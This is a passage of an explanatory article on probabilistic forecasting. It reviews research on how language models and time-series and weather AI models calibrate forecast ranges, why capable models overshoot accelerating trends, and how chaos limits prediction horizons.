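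*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o's forecasts with actual stock returns for 10,000 combinations of a stock and a month between 1926 and 2023. For each one, GPT-4o saw up to ten years of the stock's earlier monthly returns, without its name, and estimated the expected value, 10th percentile and 90th percentile of the next month's return. The actual return fell within this 80% range 76.9% of the time. The model's 10th and 90th percentiles also rose and fell with the corresponding percentiles of the stock's past returns.

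That is far better than the 36% coverage of the financial executives described earlier, though the executives forecast the whole market and were not given a table of past returns. Copying the 10th and 90th percentiles from the table would have given 79.0%. GPT-4o also made errors that don't show up in the coverage figure. Its average expected return was 2.2% a month, compared with a historical average of 1.4% and an actual average of 1.15%, yet its 10th and 90th percentiles were both lower than the historical ones.

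In another task, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rank ten stocks by their returns in the coming week and to state its confidence. Its average confidence was 73%, but its rankings were worse than chance because it favoured recent winners, while returns tended to reverse. It isn't clear what the 73% referred to, since the chance of guessing the complete order of ten stocks is one in 3.6 million. Under any reading, it was too high, because forecasters have so little information for predicting a week's returns. The same model could therefore estimate how much returns vary and still be confident about which stocks would do best.

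### Where more capable models scored worse

GPT-4o could read the spread of stock returns from the table. But when growth may suddenly stop, the past numbers contain no example of the break. Merrill and colleagues studied such quantities in *Is Capability a Liability?* (May 2026) and concluded that more capable models did worse on long forecasts.

They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and asked for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of each quantity. They scored the answers with CRPS, which evaluates the whole distribution, and ranked the models' general ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The table gives the rank correlation between ability and forecasting score. A correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse.

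| Quantity | Time ahead | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy game, six quantities | 30 turns | +0.67 |
| Strategy game, six quantities | 210 turns | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | 30 to 210 days | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a sudden drop | 30 to 210 days | +0.61 |
| Measles in US states | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| Measles in US states | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | up to 30 weeks or so | −0.54 |
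| House prices in 19 US cities | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| Influenza in US regions | one season | +0.14 |

Each test covered only 27 to 30 models, including a small one that the researchers added to some tests, so these correlations are imprecise. For the game at 210 turns, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.72 to −0.02.

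The strategy game is Freeciv, a free relative of *Civilization*, in which computer-controlled nations build cities and fight wars. *ForecastBench-Sim*, or FBSim (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), tests models on games paused at turn 60. The software writes a report on each nation's money, land, cities and history, and models forecast what will happen. The game then continues, which provides the answers. Because each game is new, no model can have read the outcome beforehand. Models could read the report, and made almost no mistakes when asked about its contents. Their forecasts got much worse further ahead, with an average CRPS nearly five times as high at 210 turns ahead as at 30.

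National treasuries were especially hard to forecast. In 91% of games, a treasury's final value was more than 40% below its peak. Lee and colleagues reported in June that, at the longest horizons, about half of the outcomes fell below the stated 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have. The correlation with ability was negative for all four quantities that often fall (treasury, land, population and cities) and positive for the two that rarely or never do (technologies and overall score). Of these six correlations, only the one for treasuries was statistically significant on its own.

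To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics with the standard SIR model, which divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected or recovered. Cases grew exponentially until the supply of susceptible people ran down or a public health measure cut transmission by 30% to 70%. The researchers gave models the first 60 days as a list of numbers, without indicating that they described a disease. More capable models again did worse. The researchers also made series that grew along a straight line before a similar drop. More capable models did better on these, even when the drop was permanent. The reversal therefore appeared only when growth had been accelerating before the drop.

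The measles data came from weekly US case reports between 1928 and 1962, before there was a vaccine, and covered 1,339 state-seasons (one season in one state). Models saw 12 weeks of rising counts and forecast up to 20 weeks ahead, past the usual peak. Merrill and colleagues required a peak of at least 50 cases but did not otherwise select seasons for severity. By contrast, they chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because growth had stopped.

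They also predicted that the reversal would appear only for quantities with accelerating growth that might break, not for every disease. Influenza grew less explosively in their data and, consistent with the prediction, showed no clear relationship between ability and score. A second influenza test used epidemics from 1919 to 1951, but only seven models qualified for it, too few to show much.

### Scale and post-training

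Capable models differ from weaker ones in many ways, including age, training data and maker, so Merrill and colleagues compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion or 405 billion parameters, before and after post-training. Each version continued each list of numbers ten times, and these continuations served as its forecast. The table shows the scores for forecasts 210 days ahead on 100 simulated epidemics, where lower is better.

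| Parameters | Median CRPS, base model | Median CRPS, after post-training | Epidemics on which post-training made the score at least ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 190 | 230 | 41% |
| 405 billion | 680 | 23,000 | 63% |

Larger model size and post-training each made the forecasts worse, and the two together made them worse than either did alone. On 100 straight-line series, post-training never made a score ten times worse. On the simulated epidemics, the post-trained 405-billion-parameter model's mean CRPS had 55 digits, although no simulated population exceeded a million.

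This is the best evidence that the pattern isn't an accident of comparing different companies' models, but it has limits. Post-training combines several steps, so the test can't show which one caused the damage. The test also involved continuing a list of numbers rather than stating five quantiles, and it used Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024.

### How a high p90 can spoil the score

Merrill and colleagues scored each quantile separately with the pinball loss and traced the reversal to the upper end of the forecasts. In the games, more capable models had better p90s at 30 turns (correlation +0.78) but worse ones at 210 turns (−0.57). Their p10s showed little change. According to them, a capable model detects exponential growth and raises its p90 to follow the trend, while its p10 stays low. If growth stops, the p90 ends up far above the outcome.

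A quantity that grows by 10% a day multiplies by nearly 500 million in 210 days. A forecaster who sees only a list of rising numbers doesn't know that they are counts of people in a town, and so can't tell that the total has a limit.

The more capable models gave wider ranges, both in the games and for measles, and most of the extra width was at the top. Their p90s also had better coverage. If width alone showed awareness of unpredictability, these models would have more of it. Their problem was how far they stretched the range.

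This also explains how CRPS and the Brier score can rate the same forecasts differently. Suppose two forecasters each put 90% on 100 cases. One puts the remaining 10% on 10,000 cases, and the other puts it on a million. The outcome is 100. Both gave a 10% chance of more than 1,000 cases, so both get a Brier score of 0.01 on that question. Their CRPS values are 99 and 9,999.

Merrill and colleagues found such a split in real forecasts. They converted the game forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts about whether a quantity would exceed its typical value. More capable models did better on these (a correlation of +0.50) but worse on the CRPS of the same forecasts (−0.51). They then tried nine thresholds on the measles forecasts, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of outcomes, and the more capable models had better Brier scores at every one. Since CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all possible thresholds,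 these models' worse CRPS must have come mostly from thresholds so high that few or no outbreaks reached them.

A forecasting contest with only yes-or-no questions might not reveal this failure at all. A hospital may be right to prefer the more capable model for predicting whether cases will exceed its capacity, but it could waste a lot of money if it orders supplies to match the model's p90.

### When a high p90 is an error

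A p90 can be correct even if it turns out to be a hundred times the actual outcome. Suppose an outbreak will reach 10,000 cases if it keeps growing and 100 if it stops. If there is a 20% chance that it keeps growing, the correct p90 is 10,000, even though the outbreak will probably stop at 100. If the chance is only 5%, the correct p90 is 100, which has an expected pinball loss of about 446, compared with about 940 for a p90 of 10,000.

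| Chance of continued growth | Expected loss, p90 of 100 | Expected loss, p90 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 990 |
| 5% | 446 | 940 |
| 10% | 891 | 891 |
| 20% | 1,782 | 792 |

The correct p90 jumps from one cluster to the other when the chance of the outbreak crosses 10%. Two forecasters who put that chance at 9% and 11% almost agree, but their p90s should differ by a factor of 100.

In the first row of the table, every outbreak in the test stops. A forecaster who gives 10,000 will lose on every question, even if one in five outbreaks keeps growing in the population the tester drew from. Judging whether models raise their p90s too readily requires knowing how often growth continues among series that look alike at the time of the forecast.

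Merrill and colleagues left out accelerating series that kept growing. They argue that such series would not help to identify the cause, which may be true, but they would help to show whether the high p90s were bad judgement or reasonable forecasts that could only score badly on this set of questions. Testing only on growth that failed is the forecaster's dilemma in reverse. The three real datasets, chosen for their crashes, have the same weakness, and the researchers acknowledge that these can't show how often models fail in ordinary use.

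### Knowing about a crisis and forecasting through it

Telling a model what the numbers represent might help. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and start date for COVID-19, the correlation moved from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the city removed the reversal for housing, and information about the subject weakened the reversal for simulated epidemics and measles. A vaguer warning that the trend "may or may not continue" had little effect except for housing.

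Part of the improvement may come from memory, since the course of COVID-19 in each country is widely published and a model that knows the country and date may recall what happened next. For measles, Merrill and colleagues guarded against this by telling the models only that the series showed a communicable disease. The correlation at 20 weeks then went from −0.50 to −0.08 among the 23 models with enough answers.

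Naming the country made no difference to the hyperinflation forecasts. Models still forecast that prices would keep soaring, even when they could identify the crisis. The researchers asked four models what had been happening to the country's economy in each of the 12 episodes, which came from 10 countries, and 46 of the 48 answers correctly described the inflationary crisis. The other two answers, both about Indonesia from 1993 to 1997, described the boom that came before the currency collapsed.

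When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices from data for 1985 to 1989, it wrote that hyperinflation "could also stabilize (currency reform)", but it still followed the trend. Its median was about seven million times too high. A high p90 is not necessarily an error, but a median that high is, because it implies at least an even chance of prices reaching a level they did not come close to.

The 46 correct answers are weaker evidence than they seem, however, because a model can know that a country had hyperinflation without knowing when it ended. A forecaster in the middle of the crisis would also have expected prices to keep rising for some time. The models failed to use the more general fact that hyperinflations usually end within a few years, so nobody should confidently forecast four more years of one. Explaining why a model can recall this fact but leave it out of its forecast would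 require studying its internal workings.

### Too high on average, too low most of the time

At 16 weeks, only 21% of measles outcomes fell below the models' p90s, when 90% should have, and only 10% fell below the medians, so most forecasts were much too low. This is hard to reconcile with Merrill and colleagues' explanation that capable models scored badly because their p90s were too high in ordinary seasons.

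A few extremely high forecasts probably explain both facts. For measles at 16 weeks, several Mistral models had an average CRPS of around 400 cases, while OpenAI's o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Grok 4.1 averaged over 100,000. Underestimates can't produce such a score, because the CRPS of a forecast between zero and the outcome can't exceed the outcome. These models must sometimes have predicted enormous numbers of cases. The correlation uses only the models' ranks, but a single forecast like that can be enough to put a model near the bottom.

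Scoring logarithms would penalise these overestimates much less, and the measles ranking might then look quite different, since underestimates were so common. Merrill and colleagues divided the hyperinflation scores by the size of each series, but a forecast seven million times too high still outweighs all the others. The raw scores measure how often a model produces a disastrous overestimate, but they are a poor guide to how it forecasts a typical outbreak.

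The five quantiles also don't measure the most extreme outcomes. A log-normal distribution can have the same median and p90 as the Pareto distribution described earlier, but its 99.9th percentile is then only 13 times the median, compared with 63 times for the Pareto. A model could therefore give a perfect p90 and badly misjudge the one-in-a-thousand disaster, or the reverse, and this test would not detect it.

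The evidence so far is against another objection, that more reasoning would have changed the results. In the epidemic, housing and inflation tests, the researchers set nearly all the models to the lowest reasoning effort available. More reasoning might have led to forecasts that allowed for growth stopping. But among 11 models that reasoned normally in the games, the reversal at 210 turns was, if anything, stronger, at −0.56. The researchers also reran Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 on 300 measles series with much more reasoning. The models' scores at 16 and 20 weeks barely changed, though GPT-5.1 improved noticeably at 8 and 12 weeks. This rerun covered only three models and one disease, so it isn't conclusive.

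### Newer models and replayed worlds

By November the same group had tested newer models with a better method. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and replayed each simulated world 1,000 times from the same starting point. The spread of the replays shows how unpredictable each quantity is, given everything in the saved game. The researchers subtracted the score of a perfect forecast, so models lost points only for errors that a forecaster with the full saved game could have avoided. The models were given only a written report, so they could not have avoided some of these errors.

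Besides Freeciv, they used Micropolis, an open version of the city-building game *SimCity*, and Starsim, which simulates the spread of disease. They compared the models with a simple method that assumes a quantity will change much as it did in other simulated worlds.

| Simulated world | Correlation between ability and score | Models that beat the simple method |
|---|---|---|
| Micropolis | +0.82 | 11 of 24 |
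| Freeciv | +0.59 | 0 of 24 |
| Starsim, no vaccination | +0.75 | 19 of 24 |

More capable models now did better everywhere, including at every horizon in Freeciv. At the 150-turn horizon, the correlation between capability and performance had been −0.36 in May.

This doesn't overturn the earlier result, because the questions had changed too. Models no longer gave ranges for Treasuries, which had shown the clearest reversal in May. The new epidemics were also much easier to understand. In May, the models had seen only unlabelled numbers, but now one report described a town of 5,000 people where each infected person would initially infect about 1.8 others, and where 431 people had caught the disease by day 20. Better models, different questions or clearer descriptions could each explain the change of sign.

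The epidemics also show that fast growth doesn't make a quantity inherently unpredictable. Lee and colleagues put the figures from each report into the standard SIR equations and got single-number estimates that were within 2% to 12% of the true median. Only seven of the 24 models beat these estimates, even though the estimates came with no ranges. A forecaster who understands what drives the growth and what will end it can give a narrow range for a fast-growing epidemic.

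In Freeciv, the models' 90% ranges still contained only 22% to 77% of outcomes, depending on the model. At long horizons, most of the missed outcomes seem to have been above the range. At 150 turns, 56% of outcomes exceeded the p75, when at most 25% should have. Lee and colleagues went back to the measles data and found the same error was larger there, with 82% of outcomes exceeding the p75 at 20 weeks. Telling models that the numbers were about a disease did not fix this. In a smaller matched set of forecasts, 86% of outcomes exceeded the p75 without the label and 92% did with it.

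That set is not a fair sample of epidemics, because the researchers picked sizeable outbreaks and used the complete season to choose a starting point before the peak. They knew that cases would rise further, which a forecaster in 1940 could not have been sure of. This selection makes low forecasts look worse than they were, just as leaving out continued growth makes high forecasts look worse.

In Micropolis, Lee and colleagues asked models about events that occurred in no more than 5% of the replays, many of them disasters. These events occurred in 1.5% of replays on average, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. The more capable models overestimated less. Almost any forecaster will look too high on questions chosen because the event is rare, but a forecaster who used frequencies from other cities would have done better than eight of the models. A model can therefore give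 a rare disaster too much probability when a question names it, and still set its upper quantiles too low when asked how far a number will grow.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Predictions about AI itself are a familiar case of forecasters underestimating growth. Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year, and gives as an example their forecast in the summer of 2026 of a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, chosen in 2000, each with a million-dollar prize.

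A single example can't show that the forecasters were wrong, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. A long run of errors in the same direction is better evidence. Alexander cites Ben Todd's list of such failures, though a list of failed forecasts leaves out the successful ones. The failures may also share a cause. If forecasters misjudge the general pace of progress, they will be wrong about mathematics, programming and science at the same time, so ten misses may come from one mistake. Some experts doubt that AI forecasts have a special problem.

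If the pattern is real, the lesson of the crash tests is harder to apply. A model trained to distrust every accelerating trend would have done better on house prices after 2005 and on hyperinflation, but it would have underestimated AI progress even more. To do well on both, a forecaster needs some idea of what will stop the growth and when. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and epidemiologists can often estimate roughly when that will happen. Forecasters disagree about what will limit AI progress, which is a reason to give a wide range that includes continued rapid growth.

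## Chaotic systems and the horizon of prediction

Lee and colleagues could forecast simulated epidemics accurately because they knew the equations. In a chaotic system, knowing the equations is not enough, because tiny errors in the starting values grow exponentially. After some time, called the horizon, a forecast of the exact value is worthless even if the forecaster makes no other mistake.

A simple example is the logistic map, which began as a model of population growth. It replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then does the same to the result, and so on, with no chance involved at any step. Starting from 0.3, the series continues 0.84, 0.538, 0.994, 0.022, 0.088.

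Setting x = sin²θ shows how errors grow. Since 4 sin²θ (1 − sin²θ) equals sin²(2θ), each step doubles the angle θ and any error in it. The error in x changes by a factor between 0 and 4, depending on the current value of x, but over a long run it doubles per step on average. The table shows the typical error for two starting measurements, one correct to a millionth and the other to a billionth.

| Steps ahead | Error, starting from a millionth | Error, starting from a billionth |
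|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000000001 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.00003 |
| 20 | As large as the range of x | 0.001 |
| 30 | As large as the range of x | As large as the range of x |

Measuring a thousand times more precisely therefore extends the forecast by only about 10 steps. A larger budget lowers the predictability floor for the near future but hardly changes it further out.

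Mathematicians measure how fast errors grow with the Lyapunov exponent, which for this map is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693 per step. Its inverse, the Lyapunov time, is how long errors take to grow by a factor of about 2.7. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a chaotic system becomes effectively unpredictable after three to five Lyapunov times. That fits a starting error between about 5% and 1% of the system's range. A starting error of one millionth of the range allows nearly 14 Lyapunov times.

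A neural network can learn this rate from data. In *Certified World Models* (2026), researchers trained a one-step predictor on a system with several parts, one of which doubled an angle at each step. The network's errors in forecasting that part grew at a rate within 0.4% of the true exponent, and its forecasts stayed accurate for only 3 to 10 steps, depending on the error tolerance. Forecasts of another part, which settled towards a fixed value, stayed accurate for all 90 steps of the test.

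### What to forecast beyond the horizon

Past the horizon, the forecaster still knows how the values are distributed. The angle is equally likely to be anywhere between 0° and 90°, so the middle 90% of angles lie between 4.5° and 85.5°. Squaring their sines gives a 90% range of about 0.006 to 0.994. Values cluster near the ends, with about 20% below 0.1 and another 20% above 0.9, compared with 13% between 0.4 and 0.6.

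The best forecast for step 100 is this long-run distribution. The table compares it with always answering 0.5, which is the average, and with following a realistic path that no longer matches the true one.

| Forecast beyond the horizon | Expected CRPS | Expected squared error of its mean |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run distribution | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.125 |
| One realistic but wrong path | 0.41 | 0.25 |

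The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gives the best score to a forecaster who reports the whole distribution. Squared error gives that forecaster the same score as one who always answers 0.5, even though 0.5 is among the less likely values. It gives the worst score of the three to a forecaster who predicts a realistic path.

A forecaster who knows the horizon would therefore give ranges that start as narrow as the measurement allows, double in width at each step on average, and stop widening at about 0.006 to 0.994. Ranges that stay narrow are overconfident, while those that keep doubling eventually include impossible values, since x always stays between 0 and 1.

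The forecaster also has to recognise chaos. If the 4 in the formula becomes 3.2, the series soon settles into alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80, and anyone can predict it indefinitely. *ChaosBench-Logic v2* (2026) tests language models on this kind of distinction with 40,886 questions about 165 systems. The models performed differently on questions that require general rules and questions whose answer depends on a system's parameters. Some sets of answers were biased enough to correlate negatively with the correct ones. A model that can define chaos may still fail to tell whether a given equation produces it.

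### One step ahead

The best evidence that a language model can fit the spread of its predictions to a chaotic series comes from *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (2024). Liu, Boullé and colleagues gave Llama-2-13B about a thousand values of a series, written as three-digit numbers, with no instructions. They combined the model's probabilities for the next digits into a full distribution for the next value.

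One of their series was a logistic map with 3.9 in place of 4 and a little random noise added to x before each step. The map multiplies a small disturbance by about 3.1 when x is near 0.1 but by only 0.4 when x is near 0.45, so the next value is about eight times as uncertain in the first case. The spread of the model's predicted distribution rose and fell with the true spread. The same happened with a random walk whose steps grow in proportion to its level, a simple model economists use for share prices.

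Llama did adapt the width of its forecasts, since the right width changed from one step to the next and the model got no verbal hint of this. Given enough of the series, its forecasts also matched the true distribution more closely than those of a small neural network that Liu and colleagues trained on the same values. But a forecaster could do this without knowing anything about chaos, by looking up what followed similar values earlier in the series and noting how widely those outcomes varied. The test also stopped after one step, so it can't show whether the model would widen its ranges at the right rate as errors build up.

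### Copied paths and flat lines

Longer forecasts have mostly come from time-series foundation models, which are trained on large collections of numerical series to continue a new series without further training. In *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, Zhang and Gilpin (2024) tested one of these models, Amazon's Chronos, on 135 chaotic systems. For each system, they gave it 512 points from each of 20 starting positions and had it predict the next 300, about 10 Lyapunov times. They counted a forecast as valid until its percentage error first passed a fixed limit.

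The larger versions of Chronos gave valid forecasts for up to about one Lyapunov time. This was close to the result for N-BEATS, the best of several networks that Zhang and Gilpin trained separately on each series. In one example, Chronos followed the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection, for over three Lyapunov times, but starting from a different point could make the forecast much worse. After its forecast diverged from the true path, Chronos often still produced a path with the right long-run shape.

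Much of this came from copying. In a sequel, *Context parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) reduced the strategy to a few lines of code that find the earlier stretch of the series most like its latest points and repeat what came next. On the same 135 systems, this "parroting" beat Chronos and five other foundation models, using about a millionth of Chronos's computation.

Parroting improves slowly with more data. If the system's states fill a two-dimensional shape, halving the distance to the nearest match requires a record four times as long, and this delays failure only by the time it takes the error to double. For a system as complicated as the atmosphere, one estimate put the record needed for accurate forecasts by this method at around 10³⁰ years.

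TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt failed differently, often drifting towards the average of the series and staying there. Zhang and Gilpin attribute this in TimesFM and Time-MoE to training on squared error. As in the table above, once a model can no longer predict the true path, a flat line has a lower squared error than any realistic path.

Beyond the horizon, the right forecast is a spread of possible values, so neither a flat line nor a copied path is adequate. Some of these models produce ranges, but Zhang and Gilpin scored only the medians in their 2025 study, so the results are little evidence of whether the ranges widened properly. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) state in *Panda* that parroting makes models overconfident on unfamiliar series, but they cite earlier work for this and did not measure ranges themselves. Their own model, trained on 20,000 artificial chaotic systems, forecast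 9,300 unseen systems more accurately than general-purpose models did. *ChaosNexus* (2025) likewise found that general-purpose models did worse than models trained on chaotic systems.

Zhang and Gilpin got a more encouraging result when they cut the earlier part of each series into short blocks and shuffled them, which destroyed the long patterns that Chronos could copy. For long enough series, its forecasts were still better than when it saw only the last few points. They think it was learning how often the system visits each value, which is what a forecaster needs beyond the prediction horizon.

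### Whether ranges widen at the right rate

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested forecast ranges, mostly on real series such as daily shop sales and blood glucose. It compared the quantiles predicted by five foundation models with the share of outcomes that fell below them. The typical gap was about 5 percentage points or less, except on a difficult series of patent counts, where every model was overconfident.

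They also tried two artificial series for which the right ranges are known. One was pure noise, so its ranges should be equally wide however far ahead the forecast is. In the other, each value was 0.9 times the last plus a little noise, so the right range widens to about 2.3 times its one-step width over some 20 steps and then levels off. The foundation models were well calibrated on both. Neither series is chaotic, but a model that gave all noisy-looking series the same fixed range should have done badly on one of them.

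The ranges were worse when a model had to forecast further than it could in a single pass. Such a model forecasts one block, adds the result to the data, and then forecasts the next block. If it adds only its median, the next forecast uses that estimate as if it were an observation, and the range starts out narrow again. Moirai 2.0 instead continues separately from each of its quantiles, and another method continues from many random draws. All the models that worked in blocks were still overconfident at long range. With Moirai's method and short blocks, coverage often fell more than 15 points short. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast the whole period at once, showed no clear bias.

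*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) found a flaw in the usual check of such ranges. Adler and colleagues' main measure pools near and distant forecast steps, so opposite errors can cancel, as they did for the calm and wild questions. The newer study tested 14 models on 55 datasets and measured each step separately. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated and actual share of outcomes below each of nine quantiles.

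| Model | All steps pooled | Average of separate steps | Worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | 7.8 | 15.8 |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 14.9 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 16.5 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 17.1 |
| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 | 24.1 |

Measuring steps separately raised the error by 40% on average across all the models. Chance alone would raise it somewhat, because each step has fewer outcomes, but the increase was statistically significant for 86% of the combinations of model and dataset with enough forecasts to judge. Most models' ranges therefore don't change quite as they should as forecasts extend further ahead, though we can't tell from these averages whether the ranges start too wide or end too narrow. Sundial's ranges were too narrow overall, with its 80% ranges containing only 40% of outcomes.

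Another drawback of testing language models on real series is that the models' training data may include the outcomes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, compared forecasts of Google search trends before and after June 2024, when the training data of two language models ended. The language models' errors rose by 12% and 15% after that date, while those of two time-series models rose by less than 2%. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating new chaotic series, for which they can also calculate the correct range at every step.

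There is good evidence that models can learn the right spread one step ahead. Over many steps, their ranges seem to depend heavily on how they were built, including how many steps they forecast at once, which is unrelated to how fast errors grow in the system.

### Why squared error blurs the weather

Researchers have studied chaos in AI forecasts most thoroughly in weather models. AI weather models learn from about 40 years of reconstructed global weather and run thousands of times faster than conventional models, which solve the equations of the atmosphere. They now beat the best conventional models on many common measures of accuracy in forecasts up to ten days ahead.

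Early AI weather models, such as Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Google DeepMind's GraphCast, produce a single forecast. Developers trained them to keep the average error small, which blurs the forecast. Suppose a storm will bring 40 mm of rain to one of two towns, with equal chances. Forecasting 40 mm for one town and none for the other gives a total squared error of either 0 or 2 × 40² = 3,200, which averages 1,600. Forecasting 20 mm for both always gives 2 × 20² = 800. A model trained on squared error therefore learns to forecast moderate rain in both towns, even though only one will get rain.

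A storm has more possible positions the further ahead the forecast looks, so the best average of them becomes smoother. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in which single-forecast models put weather systems in the right places but underestimated extreme wind and rain.

### The missing butterfly effect

Conventional forecasters estimate uncertainty by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, and seeing how far they spread apart. In 2023 the meteorologists Tobias Selz and George Craig tried this with Pangu-Weather. When they made the starting differences very small, the forecasts spread apart more slowly than those of a conventional model.

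The butterfly effect in this strict sense is stronger than the chaos of the logistic map. In the map, errors double at the same average rate however small they are, so every thousandfold reduction in the starting error adds another 10 steps, without limit. In the atmosphere, smaller disturbances grow faster, because small-scale motions such as those in thunderclouds change within minutes or hours. Suppose halving the starting error adds two days to the forecast, halving it again adds one day, and the next halving adds half a day. If the gains keep shrinking this way, they will total less than four days however many times the error is halved. This is the theoretical reason for thinking that weather forecasts have a fixed horizon.

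Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that in every AI weather model they trained, including a diffusion model, small differences in initial conditions grew at the same rate as larger ones, as in the logistic map. In the conventional models they used for comparison, the tiniest differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. Taken literally, the AI models wrongly imply that better measurements could extend the forecast without limit.

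Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small and fast motions, rather than to training on averages, another obvious possible cause. They tested this on an artificial system called Lorenz 96, with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones. They trained six forecasting networks with the same design and the same squared-error penalty, varying only how much of the system the training data covered and how often it was sampled. A network trained only on the slow variables at long intervals showed no butterfly effect. One trained on the full system did show rapid growth of small differences, but its forecasts were about seven times worse.

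Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. Its makers released four versions, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one continuously. With 24-hour steps, forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern remained useful for 9.3 days, and small differences grew slowly. With 1-hour steps, small differences grew much as they do in a conventional model, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that this faster growth is the true butterfly effect, because even the hourly data leave out the smallest and fastest motions. The 1-hour version also produced too much variation at the smallest scales it covers.

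If they are right, AI models forecast well partly because they learn how small motions affect large ones on average, without simulating the small motions and the errors that grow in them. The slow growth of small differences would then be a side effect of a useful simplification. It would also make an ensemble built from tiny changes to the starting conditions overconfident. Chen and colleagues report that three ways of varying Pangu-Weather's starting conditions all underestimated the uncertainty of its forecasts. The slow growth matters less in ordinary use, because today's measurements of the atmosphere contain much larger errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that when the starting differences were large, they grew similarly in AI and conventional models.

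### Ensembles that learn their own spread

Newer AI models learn to produce a range of possible forecasts directly. Google DeepMind's GenCast is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it in stages into a plausible weather map that follows from the two previous maps. Different noise gives a different map. If a storm could hit either of two towns, a map is more likely to show a sharp storm in one of them than drizzle in both, because the sharp storm is more plausible.

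The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) instead adds random noise inside its AIFS-ENS network for each forecast and trains the network on CRPS, which rewards forecasts that differ from one another by the right amount. Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 and Google's NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines a neural network with physical equations, also use CRPS.

Chen and colleagues compared winds about 5.5 km up in these four AI ensembles and ECMWF's conventional ensemble, using 50 forecasts from each. Over distances of 4,000 km or more, the AI ensembles that began with too little spread matched the conventional ensemble's spread within about 12 hours, and all four then widened at about the same rate as the conventional one. At around 400 km, the conventional ensemble's spread was at its ceiling from the start, and three of the AI ensembles were close to it. NeuralGCM-ENS began with less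 than a tenth of that spread and never reached the ceiling.

For large weather patterns, these models' spread grows at roughly the right rate, and at small scales it levels off where it should. The comparison used a single starting date in June 2021, chosen for its strong storms over North America, and covered only five days. It also measured spread against another model rather than the actual weather.

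Meteorologists compare an ensemble's spread with its error using the spread-to-error ratio. *WIND* (2026) defines this as the standard deviation of the ensemble divided by the typical error of its average, with 1 as the ideal. A ratio of 0.5 means that the forecasts differ from one another half as much as they should. The ideal of 1 follows from treating the real weather as one more member of the ensemble. *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* (2025) adds that testers should first remove any constant bias, which would increase the error but not the spread. In Google DeepMind's 2024 evaluation in *Nature*, GenCast's ratios were generally close to 1, and it had a better CRPS than ECMWF's conventional ensemble on 97% of 1,320 combinations of quantity and time ahead.

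A ratio of 1 is not enough on its own, since the climatological forecaster described earlier would also get one. GenCast's ratio means more because its forecasts were also accurate. But to check whether GenCast gave wider ranges on the unpredictable days, a tester would have to group the days by forecast spread and see whether the errors were larger on days with a larger spread.

### Is two weeks the limit?

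Meteorologists have long thought that nobody can forecast a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge this with GraphCast. For twice-daily forecasts throughout 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions to make the forecasts as accurate as possible. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill beyond 30 days.

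The adjustments relied on knowing what the weather had turned out to be. In the logistic map, the true starting value lies within a millionth of the measured one and would give a perfect forecast forever. Anyone can get close to it by waiting for the series to unfold and then searching for the starting value that fits. That doesn't help a forecaster who has to answer now, and Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone could find such starting conditions in real time. Until someone does, the result doesn't lower the predictability floor.

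Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments corrected errors in the starting data and also compensated for faults in GraphCast. If the adjustments had only brought the starting conditions closer to the real atmosphere, they should have helped other models almost as much. In Pangu-Weather, the largest reduction in error was 21%, at four days.

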